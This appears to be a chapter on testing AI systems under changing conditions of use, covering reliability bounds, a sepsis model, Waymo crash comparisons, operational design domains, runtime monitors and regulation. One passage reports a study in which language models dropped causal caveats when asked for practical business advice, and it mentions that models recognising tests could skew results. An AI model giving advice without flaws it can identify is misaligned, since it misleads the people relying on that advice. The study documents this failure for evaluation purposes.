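Suppose the detector had failed three of its 30 night tests and none of the others. Its failure rate in testing would be 0.1%. Reweighting the results for the taxi firm, which uses the detector at night half the time, would raise the rate to 5%. But three failures in 30 tests are compatible with a true night-time rate of about 2% to 27%, so the firm's rate could be about 1% to 13%. Most of the 3,000 tests don't narrow this range, because they took place by day.

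Reweighting also requires the developer to know the new shares, which a firm entering a new city may have to guess. And it assumes that the failure rate within each condition stays the same. If the tests took place under bright street lamps but the taxis drive on unlit roads, the old night-time rate is wrong for the formula.

### Code that seldom runs

Conventional programs have the same problem when tests rarely reach part of the code. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) calculates how much a reliability claim about such a program can weaken when the mix of inputs it receives changes.

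Bishop considers a program whose engineers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure. Faults that cause frequent failures disappear early, so those that survive many tests tend to cause few. After *T* tests, each original fault adds less than 1/(*eT*) to the probability that the next run fails, where *e* is about 2.718. If a program began with 12 faults and has gone through 10,000 tests, that probability is below 12/27,183, or about one failure in 2,300 runs.

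This limit applies only while the profile stays the same. To adjust it, Bishop compares how often each block of code runs in testing and in use. In one of his examples, a program has three blocks of ten lines each. The first block always runs, followed by one of the other two. In testing, one of those two runs 99 times out of 100, but in use they run equally often.

| Block | Runs per test | Runs per use | Use divided by test |
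|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Branch common in tests | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Branch rare in tests | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 |

Bishop assumes that every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault, so he averages the last column, weighting each block by its length. The average is 17.2, so the limit on the failure rate becomes 17.2 times as high. The actual failure rate might not rise at all if the rare branch contains no faults. In the opposite case, where the tests divide equally between the branches and use divides 99 to 1, the average is exactly 1 and the limit does not change.

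Bishop also tried the method on a program that decides when to shut down a reactor. He ran it 10,000 times with each of three kinds of random input. When the test inputs clustered around the middle of their range and the inputs in use clustered at the extremes, the limit on the failure rate rose 346-fold. With the program's 12 known faults, the limit would rise from one failure in 2,300 runs to one in about seven. When the tests gave every value an equal chance, the worse of the two changes he tried raised the limit by only 21%. Bishop then used the measured failure rate of each known fault to check two changes of profile, and the program stayed within the adjusted limit in both.

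The mid-range inputs never reached six of the 140 blocks that could run. Bishop's formula divides by how often a block ran in testing, so a block that never ran gives an infinite factor. For these blocks, he assumes that a fault causes a failure every time the block runs, and he estimates the chance of a fault from the block's length. No test has run this code, so its limit depends on assumptions about where programmers make mistakes.

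The method is of little use for a typical image network. The network performs the same multiplications and additions on a photograph taken at night as on one taken at noon, so the formula would give a factor of 1 for almost any change in the scenes. Bishop assumes that a block's failures depend on how often it runs, but concedes that this is open to challenge because the values reaching the block can also change. In a neural network, differences between answers come from those values.

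### When similar conditions give different results

Testers never sample the exact conditions of use. No two photographs of a street are identical, and testing would be pointless if a result applied only to the photographs in the test. An engineer could therefore object that testing similar conditions is enough, because they usually give similar results. For example, someone who has tested a bridge with loads of 10 and 20 tonnes does not need to test it with 15.

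The reasoning about the bridge is sound because engineers know how steel responds to a growing load, but software can change its behaviour abruptly. If one line of code treats values above 20 differently, a program can give a correct answer at 20 and crash at 21. Neural networks can also change abruptly, and some attacks change a network's output by altering an image in ways people can't see. Results can carry over to other conditions, as the objection says, but testers need evidence about which differences matter to the system and can't rely only on their own sense of what is similar.

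A few words in a request can greatly affect how a language model responds. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four leading models business data that did not justify any conclusion about causes. In one scenario, a firm's staff wrote reports 40% faster after adopting AI, but the firm had improved its workflow at the same time. Okumura calls a model's tendency to point out such problems and withhold judgement *causal caution*.

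Each of the six scenarios came in two versions with the same figures. The academic version asked the model to examine the data academically and logically from the perspective of causal relationships. The practical version asked for advice that a manager could use at a meeting. Okumura ran each version ten times on each of the four models, which produced 480 responses. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models tested, scored the responses from 0 to 3. A response counted as cautious if it scored at least 2, which required it to name a specific alternative explanation.

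Depending on the model, between 92% and 100% of the academic responses were cautious, compared with 7% to 18% of the practical ones. Among the practical requests, one asked how the company should judge the matter, and 34 of the 40 responses to it were cautious. The other five asked for a recommendation or help presenting one, and only one of their 200 responses was cautious. Okumura noticed this division after seeing the results. Because there was only one scenario of the first type, its subject might have mattered as much as its wording.

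In a second experiment, Okumura asked the models to reconsider each practical response from the perspective of causal relationships. Between 71% and 100% of the responses that had lacked caution then showed it. The models could usually identify the problem, but they seldom mentioned it when asked for a recommendation.

The academic version nearly asked for what Okumura was measuring, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of an academic setting. All the prompts were in Japanese and about companies adopting AI, and each model's 60 responses in each version came from only six prompts. The only human check covered 50 practical responses from one model. We therefore can't tell how large the effect would be under other conditions.

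But benchmark questions also tend to make clear which skill they test, so a developer could easily make the same mistake. Testing these models only on the academic version would have given a figure of 98%. If nine out of ten requests at a consulting firm resembled the practical version, the operational profile formula would give the firm a figure of about 23%. This gap can arise even if the models don't recognise that they are being tested, and such recognition could make results differ further.

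### A sepsis model at another hospital

The sepsis model with the high false alarm rate that Sánchez describes came from Epic Systems, which supplies patient record software to many US hospitals. Epic developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and reported an *AUC* of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

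In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on records from the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays, although sepsis occurred in only 7%.

Part of the difference may have come from the patients, but the two evaluations also defined the outcome differently. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria as well as diagnosis codes. Karandeep Singh, who led the team, argued that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. An alert is most useful before they recognise it. Epic replied that the study had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. If so, Epic's figures depended on that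 tuning as one of their conditions.

Patients can also change while the hospital and the software stay the same. In a second study from 2021, Wong and other researchers counted the model's alerts at 24 US hospitals around the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The hospitals postponed planned operations and had 35% fewer patients in total, but the number of alerts per day rose by 43%. The remaining patients were sicker on average, so many of the extra alerts may have been justified. Even so, a hospital that had planned its nurses' work around the earlier number would have had more alerts than it had planned for.

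Epic revised the model in 2022. According to the health news site STAT, the company changed the model's input data and its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it in care.

### What driving records can support

With records from actual use, nobody has to guess the operational profile. Driverless cars have produced a great many such records through several reporting schemes, but Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that people often use them for comparisons the schemes were not designed to support.

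California required companies to report the miles their test vehicles drove and every *disengagement*, in which the automation switches off or a human driver takes over. These reports are a reasonable account of one company's testing on the state's public roads, but a poor basis for ranking companies. Suppose two companies use identical software that disengages once in 1,000 miles in the suburbs and once in 100 miles downtown. If one drives 90% of its test miles in the suburbs and the rest downtown, it would report 1.9 disengagements per 1,000 miles, while the other, with the reverse split, would report 9.1. As Lin and colleagues note, the reports also left out testing in other states, on private roads and in simulation, and California has since changed its rules, which complicates comparisons between years.

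The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. The requirement was mainly meant to help find defects and enforce recalls, and the reports suit this because even one crash can expose a fault. They do not include mileage, so a crash rate cannot be calculated from them alone. Espeland (2026) warns in NHTSA's slides on these crashes, *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, that "no safety claims are being made".

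Even the number of crashes is hard to get from the reports. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 federal records from 2021 to 2024, which came to 977 incidents after they removed duplicates. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, those in which a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. Of the remaining 736, they judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% to the police. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, accounted for 89 of these and its competitor Zoox for ten, but these counts don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous, because Zoox's mileage is unknown.

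Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same places. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation that car insurers fund. It reports that Waymo's cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Waymo's own comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. By its count, the cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. They had about three of these more serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

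| Area | Police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 (IIHS) | Injury crashes, to June 2026 (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | not included | 87% fewer |
| All areas | 68% fewer | 82% fewer |

The Austin figure from IIHS comes from a small sample, since Waymo had only begun limited operation there in 2024. For San Francisco, the two analyses cover different dates, count different crashes and use different human drivers for comparison. Waymo weights the human crash rate by where its cars drive in each city, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. Dense districts usually have higher crash rates, so if Waymo's taxis spend much of their time there, its method will tend to give a more favourable result and is also fairer. When IIHS counted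 only injury crashes across all the areas, it found 81% fewer, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

### How far Waymo's figures reach

Waymo's adjustment for location is an example of reweighting limited by the available data. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the figures for human mileage are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day. The comparison makes Waymo look worse than it should if its taxis do a larger share of their driving late at night than other cars do, and better than it should if they do a smaller share.

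The overall reduction of 82% also depends on how Waymo divides its miles between cities. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had. If the same cars had driven half their miles in Phoenix and half in Los Angeles, at the rates Waymo reports for each, the reduction would have been 68%. Removing the correction for injury crashes that human drivers never report to the police has a smaller effect, lowering the reduction to about 74%.

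The benefit is still large after these calculations, and it is fairly consistent from one area to another. That consistency is the kind of evidence needed to answer the objection about similar conditions. Waymo opened its service to everyone in Houston and Dallas in August 2026. Its record in the five earlier areas is good reason to expect that it will have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on similar streets in those cities too.

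The record is much less informative about Waymo's other plans. In the summer of 2026, Waymo announced that it was preparing for driverless operation in Denver, where it often snows, and for a service in London, where cars drive on the left. None of the areas in the comparison has much snow, and all are in the United States. The comparison also leaves out motorways, because Waymo had driven too few miles on them.

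Waymo combines the results of all its software releases, because dividing the miles between them would make each result less precise. The figures are therefore an average for the fleet, weighted towards recent years, when it drove most. They cannot show whether the newest release is better or worse than the one before. Waymo relies on separate tests and a safety case to approve each release. It also considers its mileage too small to compare deaths separately, even though the total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed in a test with no deaths.

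### An evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues propose that anyone using operational data to compare AI systems should first write an *evaluation contract* stating the assumptions that connect the data to the claim. They identify five kinds of mismatch that can undermine such a claim, and the contract has a part for each. The table applies the contract to Waymo's figure for injury crashes.

| Part of the contract | What it would state for Waymo's figure |
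|---|---|
| The capability and how to measure it | Avoiding injuries, measured by crashes in which anybody reported an injury |
| The amount of use | 271.3 million miles without a human driver |
| The conditions | Surface streets in five US metropolitan areas, up to June 2026 |
| How events enter the records | Federal crash reports for Waymo, and police reports for human drivers with a correction for unreported injuries |
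| Who controls the data and the comparison | Waymo supplies the mileage and the crash reports, and its researchers helped to build the human benchmark |

A claim can state its conditions and still mislead, because the conditions are only one row. Even if Epic had named the three health systems behind its sepsis figures, a hospital with similar patients might still have been disappointed, because the model's definition of sepsis did not match what doctors needed. The first part of a contract would have given the hospital a reason to ask about that definition.

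The last part is the hardest to satisfy. A company usually has the best information about how much people use its system and what happened in each failure, but it also has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues would still include companies in evaluation, since outsiders often could not do it without them, but they recommend openness about methods, independent replication and outside audits. Teoh and colleagues' work is a partial example. They judged the crash reports themselves, but they had to take the mileage from Waymo and could not calculate rates for companies that publish no mileage. They also warn that reading every crash report by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

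The contract is still a proposal, and the paper proposing it does not try it on a new evaluation. Careful researchers already do much of what it asks, and a specialised checklist for studies of automated driving overlaps with it. The contract's most practical recommendation is to decide what to record before a system goes into service. If a taxi firm does not log which miles its cars drive in the dark, it may be impossible to work out their night-time crash rate later, even with a complete list of crashes.

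## How conditions of use are written down and kept to

The evaluation contract that Lin and colleagues propose describes the conditions behind existing or future data. A developer who sells an AI system must also tell customers in advance where and how they may use it. This statement must be precise enough for a tester to draw test cases from it, and for somebody to notice when the system is being used outside the stated conditions.

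### What a statement of conditions contains

Suppose a developer sells the pedestrian detector to a taxi firm as part of an automated driving system. A usable statement of the conditions of use would have six parts, shown in the table with invented limits.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Detect people up to 60 metres ahead, so that the car can brake for them |
| Users | Drivers whom the firm has trained to take over |
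| Inputs | Images from one model of camera, mounted behind a clean windscreen |
| Surroundings | Lit city streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, in dry weather or light rain |
| Excluded cases | Snow, fog, level crossings and roadworks |
| At the boundary | Warn the driver, and stop at the roadside if nobody takes over within ten seconds |

Some exclusions repeat what the permitted surroundings already imply, such as excluding snow when the system may be used only in dry weather. Others, such as roadworks, add a limit, because a lit city street can have roadworks and a driver who read only the fourth row would assume that the system could handle them.

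The car industry has long discussed the need for such limits. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, three engineers at the Japanese car-parts maker Denso, compared them to the scope of a warranty in *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning* (2018). They argued that nobody can assure the quality of a learned system without first defining its environment.

### The operational design domain

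An operational design domain is the set of operating conditions for which engineers have designed an automated system. It covers mainly the system's surroundings. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), the international standard for describing the domain of a self-driving vehicle, sorts the conditions into three groups. Scenery covers fixed things such as roads, junctions and tunnels. Environmental conditions include weather, light and wireless connections. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

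A British forerunner, BSI's *PAS 1883:2020* (2020), sets out units for many of these attributes and suggests bands for some of them.

| Attribute | Measure | Suggested bands |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Millimetres per hour | Light below 2.5, moderate to 7.6, heavy to 50, violent to 100, cloudburst above 100 |
| Snow | How far a person can see | Light above 1 km, moderate from 0.5 to 1 km, heavy below 0.5 km |
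| Light | Lux | Day above 2,000, night below 1, low light in between |
| Wind | Metres per second, as an average and in gusts | Thirteen bands, from calm to hurricane force |

BSI withdrew this document in March 2025, after its content had contributed to the ISO standard. Its successor, *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), is a guide to applying that standard.

Even a number with a unit can be ambiguous. Rain varies within seconds and over tens of metres, so the rain falling on a car may be much heavier than the average for the district. BSI therefore required anyone who set a rain limit to state the period and area over which the rain is averaged. Visibility has a different problem. It describes what human eyes can see, so it applies directly only to sensors that use visible light.

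Mistakes in the wording are also easy to make. BSI wrote one sample domain both as a checklist and as sentences. The checklist permits motorways, and the sentences add that the vehicle must not use them in rain, which a simple checklist cannot express. Both versions limit bends to a "radius of curvature" of up to 1/500 of a metre, which taken literally allows only bends with a radius of two millimetres or less. BSI presumably meant a radius of at least 500 metres. An engineer would guess this, but a program checking the car's route against the domain would apply the limit as written.

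A second sample of written conditions comes from a trial of automated vehicles in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. It permits wind up to 15 metres per second and rain up to 10 millimetres per hour. The checklist version allows snow and standing water in "small depths only", but the version written in sentences allows both without mentioning depth. An operator who had only the sentences could reasonably send a vehicle through a deep puddle.

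ISO distinguishes the design domain from two other domains. The *target operational domain* is the set of conditions where somebody wants to use the vehicle, and the *current operational domain* is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. ISO accepts that no practical description of a design domain will cover everything that can happen in the target domain, so developers need an objective boundary between the design and target domains, and a safe manoeuvre for when the vehicle crosses it.

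### Permitted values and probabilities

A list of permitted values does not include how probable each value is, but the failure rate depends on those probabilities. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) gives the example of two testers who both use only permitted animals but measure 94% and 86% accuracy for the same program, because one shows it mostly cats and the other mostly dogs.

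Wiesbrock, who works for a software company in Berlin, would make these probabilities part of the domain, so that it includes the operational profile. Since nobody could write down a probability for every combination of weather, track, signal and traffic, experts using Wiesbrock's method estimate how common each value is by itself and describe how one attribute influences another, for example that there are fewer pedestrians on rainy days. Software then calculates the probabilities of the combinations, and the tester draws test cases at random according to those probabilities.

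The domain can then support a rule for when to stop testing. Let *p*₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate and *p* the rate that the developer expects. The number of random tests needed to tell them apart is about

*n* = [*z*₁√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₂√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*)²

Here *z*₁ and *z*₂ depend on the risk of error that the tester accepts in each direction, and both are 1.645 for a risk of 5%. If *p*₀ is 1% and *p* is 0.5%, the tester needs about 3,100 tests. Under the rule of three, 299 tests are enough if the system passes them all, but a system with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of doing so.

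A system can meet its average failure rate over the domain and still work badly for one group of people. Wiesbrock imagines a train that may fail to detect a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. It fails to detect people with light skin once in ten billion cases and people with dark skin once in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit. The domain therefore needs a maximum failure rate for each group as well as an overall one. Kuwajima and colleagues sketched a similar approach in 2018, in a table that assigned rainy nights 10% of driving and a separate target for recognising pedestrians.

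A domain stated as probabilities is harder to enforce than one stated as a list. A car with suitable sensors can detect snow within seconds and stop. If snow rises from 1% to 3% of the fleet's driving, the car cannot detect that during a single journey, and the taxi firm would have to find it in its logs, perhaps after a whole winter. A developer who quotes a failure rate needs both kinds of domain, because the list determines when the system may run and the probabilities determine that rate.

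### Boundaries drawn by experts and from data

Experts usually draw up a domain early in development, before anyone has much experience with the system. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) gives them a procedure that starts from a hazard, such as a self-parking car failing to detect a pedestrian, and works back through the events that could cause it. Detecting a pedestrian depends on fog, rain, light, the angle of the sun and the car's speed, so each of these becomes an attribute with measurable limits.

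The next step is to refine the limits using simulated drives. A program looks for thresholds that separate the safe drives from the unsafe ones, and turns them into rules. An expert should then read the rules, because they can contradict each other, as two do in the published example. One forbids driving above about 44 km/h under certain conditions of light and fog. The other permits speeds above about 57 km/h under the same conditions if there is little rain, so a car doing 60 km/h in dry weather under those conditions is both forbidden and permitted.

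Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the whole boundary from records of past operation. Their method places a smooth hill around every recorded situation, with height 1 at the record itself and falling towards 0 further away. If the hills around a new situation have heights *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on at that point, its closeness to the data is

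1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…

Heights of 0.6 and 0.5 give 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. The situation belongs to the domain if this number is at least a set threshold. The researchers choose the threshold by setting some records aside and deciding what share of them they are willing to exclude wrongly.

They tested the method on two experimental aircraft collision-avoidance systems, one for vertical manoeuvres and one for horizontal. Experts had already defined the correct domain for each system, so the researchers could check the results. With a threshold that would exclude 10% of genuine records, over 99% of the test situations the method accepted belonged to the domain. But it accepted only 59% of the situations in the vertical system's domain and 46% of those in the horizontal system's, mostly because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of either domain.

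A simpler approach is to use a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data. The hull also includes any gaps in the data, even dangerous ones. When the researchers removed one region from the vertical system's data, the hull wrongly accepted 55% of test situations from that region. Their own method accepted 4%, and 0.6% once they had supplied examples of forbidden situations.

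Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their boundary shows where data are plentiful, which may differ from where the system is safe. If taxis have often driven through fog without an accident, fog will be inside the domain, even if the detector was failing and pedestrians were getting out of the way. A safe condition that nobody has recorded will be outside it. The researchers present the method as a supplement to expert judgement, which seems right. Experts can use the data to find combinations they overlooked, and can remove situations in which the system was only lucky.

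### Certifying a runway detector

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) go through every step from a domain to a test result in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft, and Moss was at Stanford University. Their neural network finds the corners of a runway in a camera image, and other software calculates the aircraft's position from them.

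They began with the consequences of failure. If the network misses the runway, the aircraft still has satellite navigation and, at many airports, a radio landing system. They therefore rated this failure "major" and allowed it in one of every 10,000 approaches. For a failure they rated catastrophic, such as a wrong reading of the aircraft's pitch, the limit was one in a billion.

The domain was a set of probabilities. The worked example used only two dimensions, the angle of descent and the distance to the runway. The angle averaged 3 degrees and ranged from 1 to 7, while the distance ranged from 0 to 4 nautical miles, with short distances more likely. A fuller version would add the aircraft's roll, the location, the elevation and the time of day.

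The images were divided by flight, so that images from the same landing could not appear in both training and final testing. A separate certification team would hold 3,488 real images, from nine flights, that the developers never saw. If the network failed on some of them, the team would describe the type of failure without handing over the images. Developers who had the images could train the network to pass the test without improving it in general.

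The training data deliberately included every runway that Xwing's airline expected to use, at 65 airports. This helps the network on those runways, but it means that a good test result would be much weaker evidence about airports the network had never seen than about the airline's routes.

The certification images alone could not have shown that the network met its target. By the rule of three, showing that takes about 30,000 approaches without a failure. Even if all 3,488 images were independent, a perfect score would only rule out failure rates above about one in 1,160, and images from nine flights are far from independent. Durand and colleagues estimated the failure rate from simulated images. A program selected which combinations of angle and distance to test, concentrating on the border between success and failure, and mapped where the network failed. They recommended collecting real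 flight data at the same points to check the simulator.

As an illustration, the researchers stopped the program after 33 rounds, when it gave an estimated failure rate of 0.58%, 58 times the limit. An applicant with that result could improve the network or narrow the domain. Most of the failures were far from the runway, so the researchers suggested switching the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of it, which they said would bring the failure rate within the limit.

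With the narrower domain, the aircraft would have to do without the camera in about 18% of the sampled situations, those more than 2 nautical miles away. The target is a failure rate per approach, but the program samples single positions, and every approach passes through many of them. Engineers would have to decide how many missed images make a failed approach before they could compare the program's results with the target.

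### Counting the combinations

Two dimensions are easy to map, but a realistic domain has many more. Ten attributes that can each take five values give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. A simulator that ran one test a second would need 113 days to try each combination once. Passing a single test would still be weak evidence that the system handles that combination, because a system that fails half the time on it has an even chance of passing.

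Engineers who test conventional software often settle for making sure that every pair of values appears in at least one test. Two attributes with five values each have 25 pairs, so at least 25 tests are necessary. Each test sets all ten attributes, so it covers 45 pairs, one for every two attributes. There are 1,125 pairs altogether, so 25 tests would be just enough if no pair appeared twice. Mathematicians have shown that this is possible for at most six attributes with five values each. Ten attributes therefore need somewhat more than 25 tests, but still a tiny fraction of the 9.8 million possible combinations.

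Pair coverage works when a failure depends on only one or two values. Suppose the pedestrian detector fails when it is dark, the road is wet and a car is approaching with its headlights on. Pair coverage guarantees a test with a dark, wet road, one with headlights in the dark, and one with headlights on a wet road, but these may be three separate tests that the detector passes. The ten attributes have 15,000 combinations of three values, and 25 tests can include at most 3,000 of them.

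Pair coverage also cannot produce a failure rate for actual use. It gives rare values about as many tests as common ones, so a cloudburst counts as much as a dry day. This is Wiesbrock's main objection to it, and in experiments Wiesbrock cites, even rough estimates of the real probabilities gave better results. A tester can use pair coverage to search for faults, then draw a new random sample from the domain to estimate how often the system fails.

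Neither method covers an attribute that nobody listed. In *No Trust without regulation!*, Terrier (2023) describes testing as fundamental for AI but unsatisfactory, partly because engineers struggle even to define what covering all situations would mean. Terrier directs programmes at CEA-List, which also publishes guidance on verifying neural networks.

### Narrow and broad domains

A developer can make testing easier by permitting fewer conditions of use. If the ten attributes had two values each, there would be 1,024 combinations instead of 9.8 million. The developer could test all 1,024 many times and make a much stronger claim about them.

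Narrow conditions of use limit how often customers can use a system. Suppose a driverless taxi may drive only when ten unrelated conditions all hold, and each holds 95% of the time. The taxi can then work only about 60% of the time. Google's eye-screening software was similarly limited in the Thai clinics because it required photographs of a certain quality.

A narrow domain also has more boundaries to cross, and people may not notice crossing them. A taxi limited to lit streets in light rain could leave its domain several times in one trip because of a broken street lamp, a shower and a set of roadworks. The developer's figure would be correct for the domain, but much of the firm's driving would be outside the domain. A broad domain avoids some of these crossings but requires many more tests or a weaker claim.

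Some conditions matter but are hard to measure. A camera may not distinguish black ice from a wet road, and no sensor on the car can measure how tired the driver is. A developer can always assume the worst about such a condition, or measure something related to it, such as the temperature of the road. But assuming ice on every wet road would keep speeds down all winter, and the temperature would be a misleading sign of ice where somebody had just spread salt.

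Other conditions are missing because nobody thought of them. BSI required that people be able to add attributes to a domain later, and suggested widening the domain gradually during development. A developer often learns of a missing attribute from a failure. This is a reason to start with a small domain that people watch closely, even if the developer expects the system to work outside it.

### Noticing that the system has left its domain

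A written limit protects people only if something enforces it. BSI required an automated driving system to monitor itself and the conditions around it, though during a trial a safety driver or remote dispatcher could do the monitoring instead. Neither BSI nor ISO set technical requirements for how to monitor.

One type of monitor measures the conditions, for example with a rain sensor or a light meter, and can compare each reading with the written limit. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance feed such measurements into a statistical model that estimates how far to trust the parking car's detector at that moment. The estimate can fall when moderate fog and a low sun occur together, even if each would be acceptable alone.

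Another type of monitor checks whether the AI's output makes sense. Durand and colleagues have one that checks whether the network is confident enough, whether it has found the expected runway, whether the four corners form a possible shape and whether the aircraft's position has suddenly jumped. This can catch some problems that nobody listed in the domain. For example, if an insect on the lens distorts the picture, the corners may no longer form a possible runway, so the monitor can detect a problem without a sensor for insects. It will miss plausible errors, such as mistaking a taxiway of the right shape in nearly the right place for the runway.

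The claim about the system then depends on how well the monitor works. Suppose the pedestrian detector fails on 0.1% of permitted scenes and 10% of snowy ones, and snow falls during 2% of the firm's driving. With no monitor, the overall failure rate is about 0.3%. A monitor that stops the car in 95% of snowy scenes cuts this to 0.11%, and one that stops it in half of them cuts it to 0.2%. The monitor therefore needs its own tests in snow, even though the system is not meant to be used there.

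False alarms also matter. With the threshold that Christensen and colleagues used for the collision-avoidance systems, about one in ten genuine situations would count as outside the domain, and a pilot would soon ignore a warning that came on so often. Their measure of closeness falls gradually, though, so engineers could use it to set several levels of warning and save the strongest for situations far from any data.

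### What happens at the boundary

When a self-driving vehicle is about to leave its domain, it can prompt a person to take over, continue in a more limited way, or carry out a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which brings it to a stable stop. All of these take time. BSI gives the example of a vehicle that may travel at 70 miles an hour in dry weather and 40 in rain. If rain starts suddenly and the vehicle slows at a gentle 2 metres per second each second, it drives outside its domain for almost seven seconds and about 165 metres before it is back within its limit.

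Developers have to test slightly beyond the boundary of the domain, or set the warning to trigger far enough inside it. ISO recommends test scenarios inside, outside and at the edge of the domain. Those outside are meant to show that the system refuses to start, or hands over safely, in situations it was not designed for.

Stopping is sometimes unsafe. An aircraft on final approach has to keep flying, so if its camera system becomes unreliable, the aircraft has to use its other instruments or abandon the landing. A medical program can withhold its answer, as the eye-screening software did, but then somebody has to make sure the patient sees a specialist. Any such fallback needs the same kind of evidence as the system itself, because the fallback will operate in the worst conditions.

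Where no sensor can check a condition, the developer has to rely on instructions. The taxi firm, for example, can tell its drivers to clean the windscreen and avoid roadworks. Instructions are weaker than an automatic lock because people forget them or never read them. For simpler driver assistance, BSI advised that drivers should be unable to switch on a feature when its conditions are not met. A developer can do this only for conditions the car can detect, so the instructions have to cover the conditions that are hardest to recognise.

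### Testing again after a change

Test results for one version of a system may not hold for the next, and even moving a model to different hardware can alter the model. The runway detector had to be converted to run on a computer that fits in an aircraft, and the conversion could round the network's numbers or merge some of its layers. Durand and colleagues therefore ran the final tests on the converted network. They also propose giving every set of images and labels a digital fingerprint that changes if anybody edits the data, so that an inspector can establish which model passed which test.

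The surroundings can change while the system stays the same. Kuwajima and colleagues expected the data from actual use to drift further from the test data over time, and wanted developers to keep comparing the two. For example, a taxi firm might find that electric scooters have become common since its detector was tested. The written domain has no entry for scooters and the tests contained hardly any, so the firm needs new tests just as much as if the developer had retrained the network.

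### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers conditions of use under the term *intended purpose*, which it defines as the use that a system's provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider's instructions, technical documents and advertising all help determine the intended purpose. A company therefore cannot limit a system to daytime driving in the manual and advertise it for night driving.

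*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* means use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems have to assess the risks of such misuse as well as of intended use. If drivers will predictably leave the pedestrian detector on in fog, writing "not for use in fog" does not free the provider from assessing that risk. High-risk systems include many used in recruitment, credit and education, and many that are part of regulated products such as medical devices.

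Instructions for these systems must state the intended purpose, the level of accuracy that the provider tested, and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Organisations that use the systems must follow the instructions and monitor how the systems operate. A firm that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the legal responsibilities of a provider.

A *substantial modification* is a change made after the system goes on sale that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. It requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning in use, the provider can describe certain changes in advance, and these do not count as substantial. Most providers of high-risk systems outside regulated products may carry out the assessment themselves,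 so an outside body may never check the planned changes before they sell the system.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the EU AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The date for AI inside products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says the amendments mainly concern deadlines and supervision and leave the Act's risk-based approach unchanged. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

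### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices for an *intended use*, the general purpose for which the manufacturer offers the device. The *indications for use* add which disease the device is for and which patients. As in Europe, the regulator can consider advertising and other statements as well as the label when it determines the intended use.

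The FDA's April 2018 authorisation of IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy like Google's system in Thailand, shows how specific these conditions can be. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and photographs from one model of camera. The FDA advised against using the program on pregnant patients, because the disease can progress very quickly during pregnancy. These conditions specify the task, patients, inputs and excluded cases, and a clinic can check each of them before taking a photograph.

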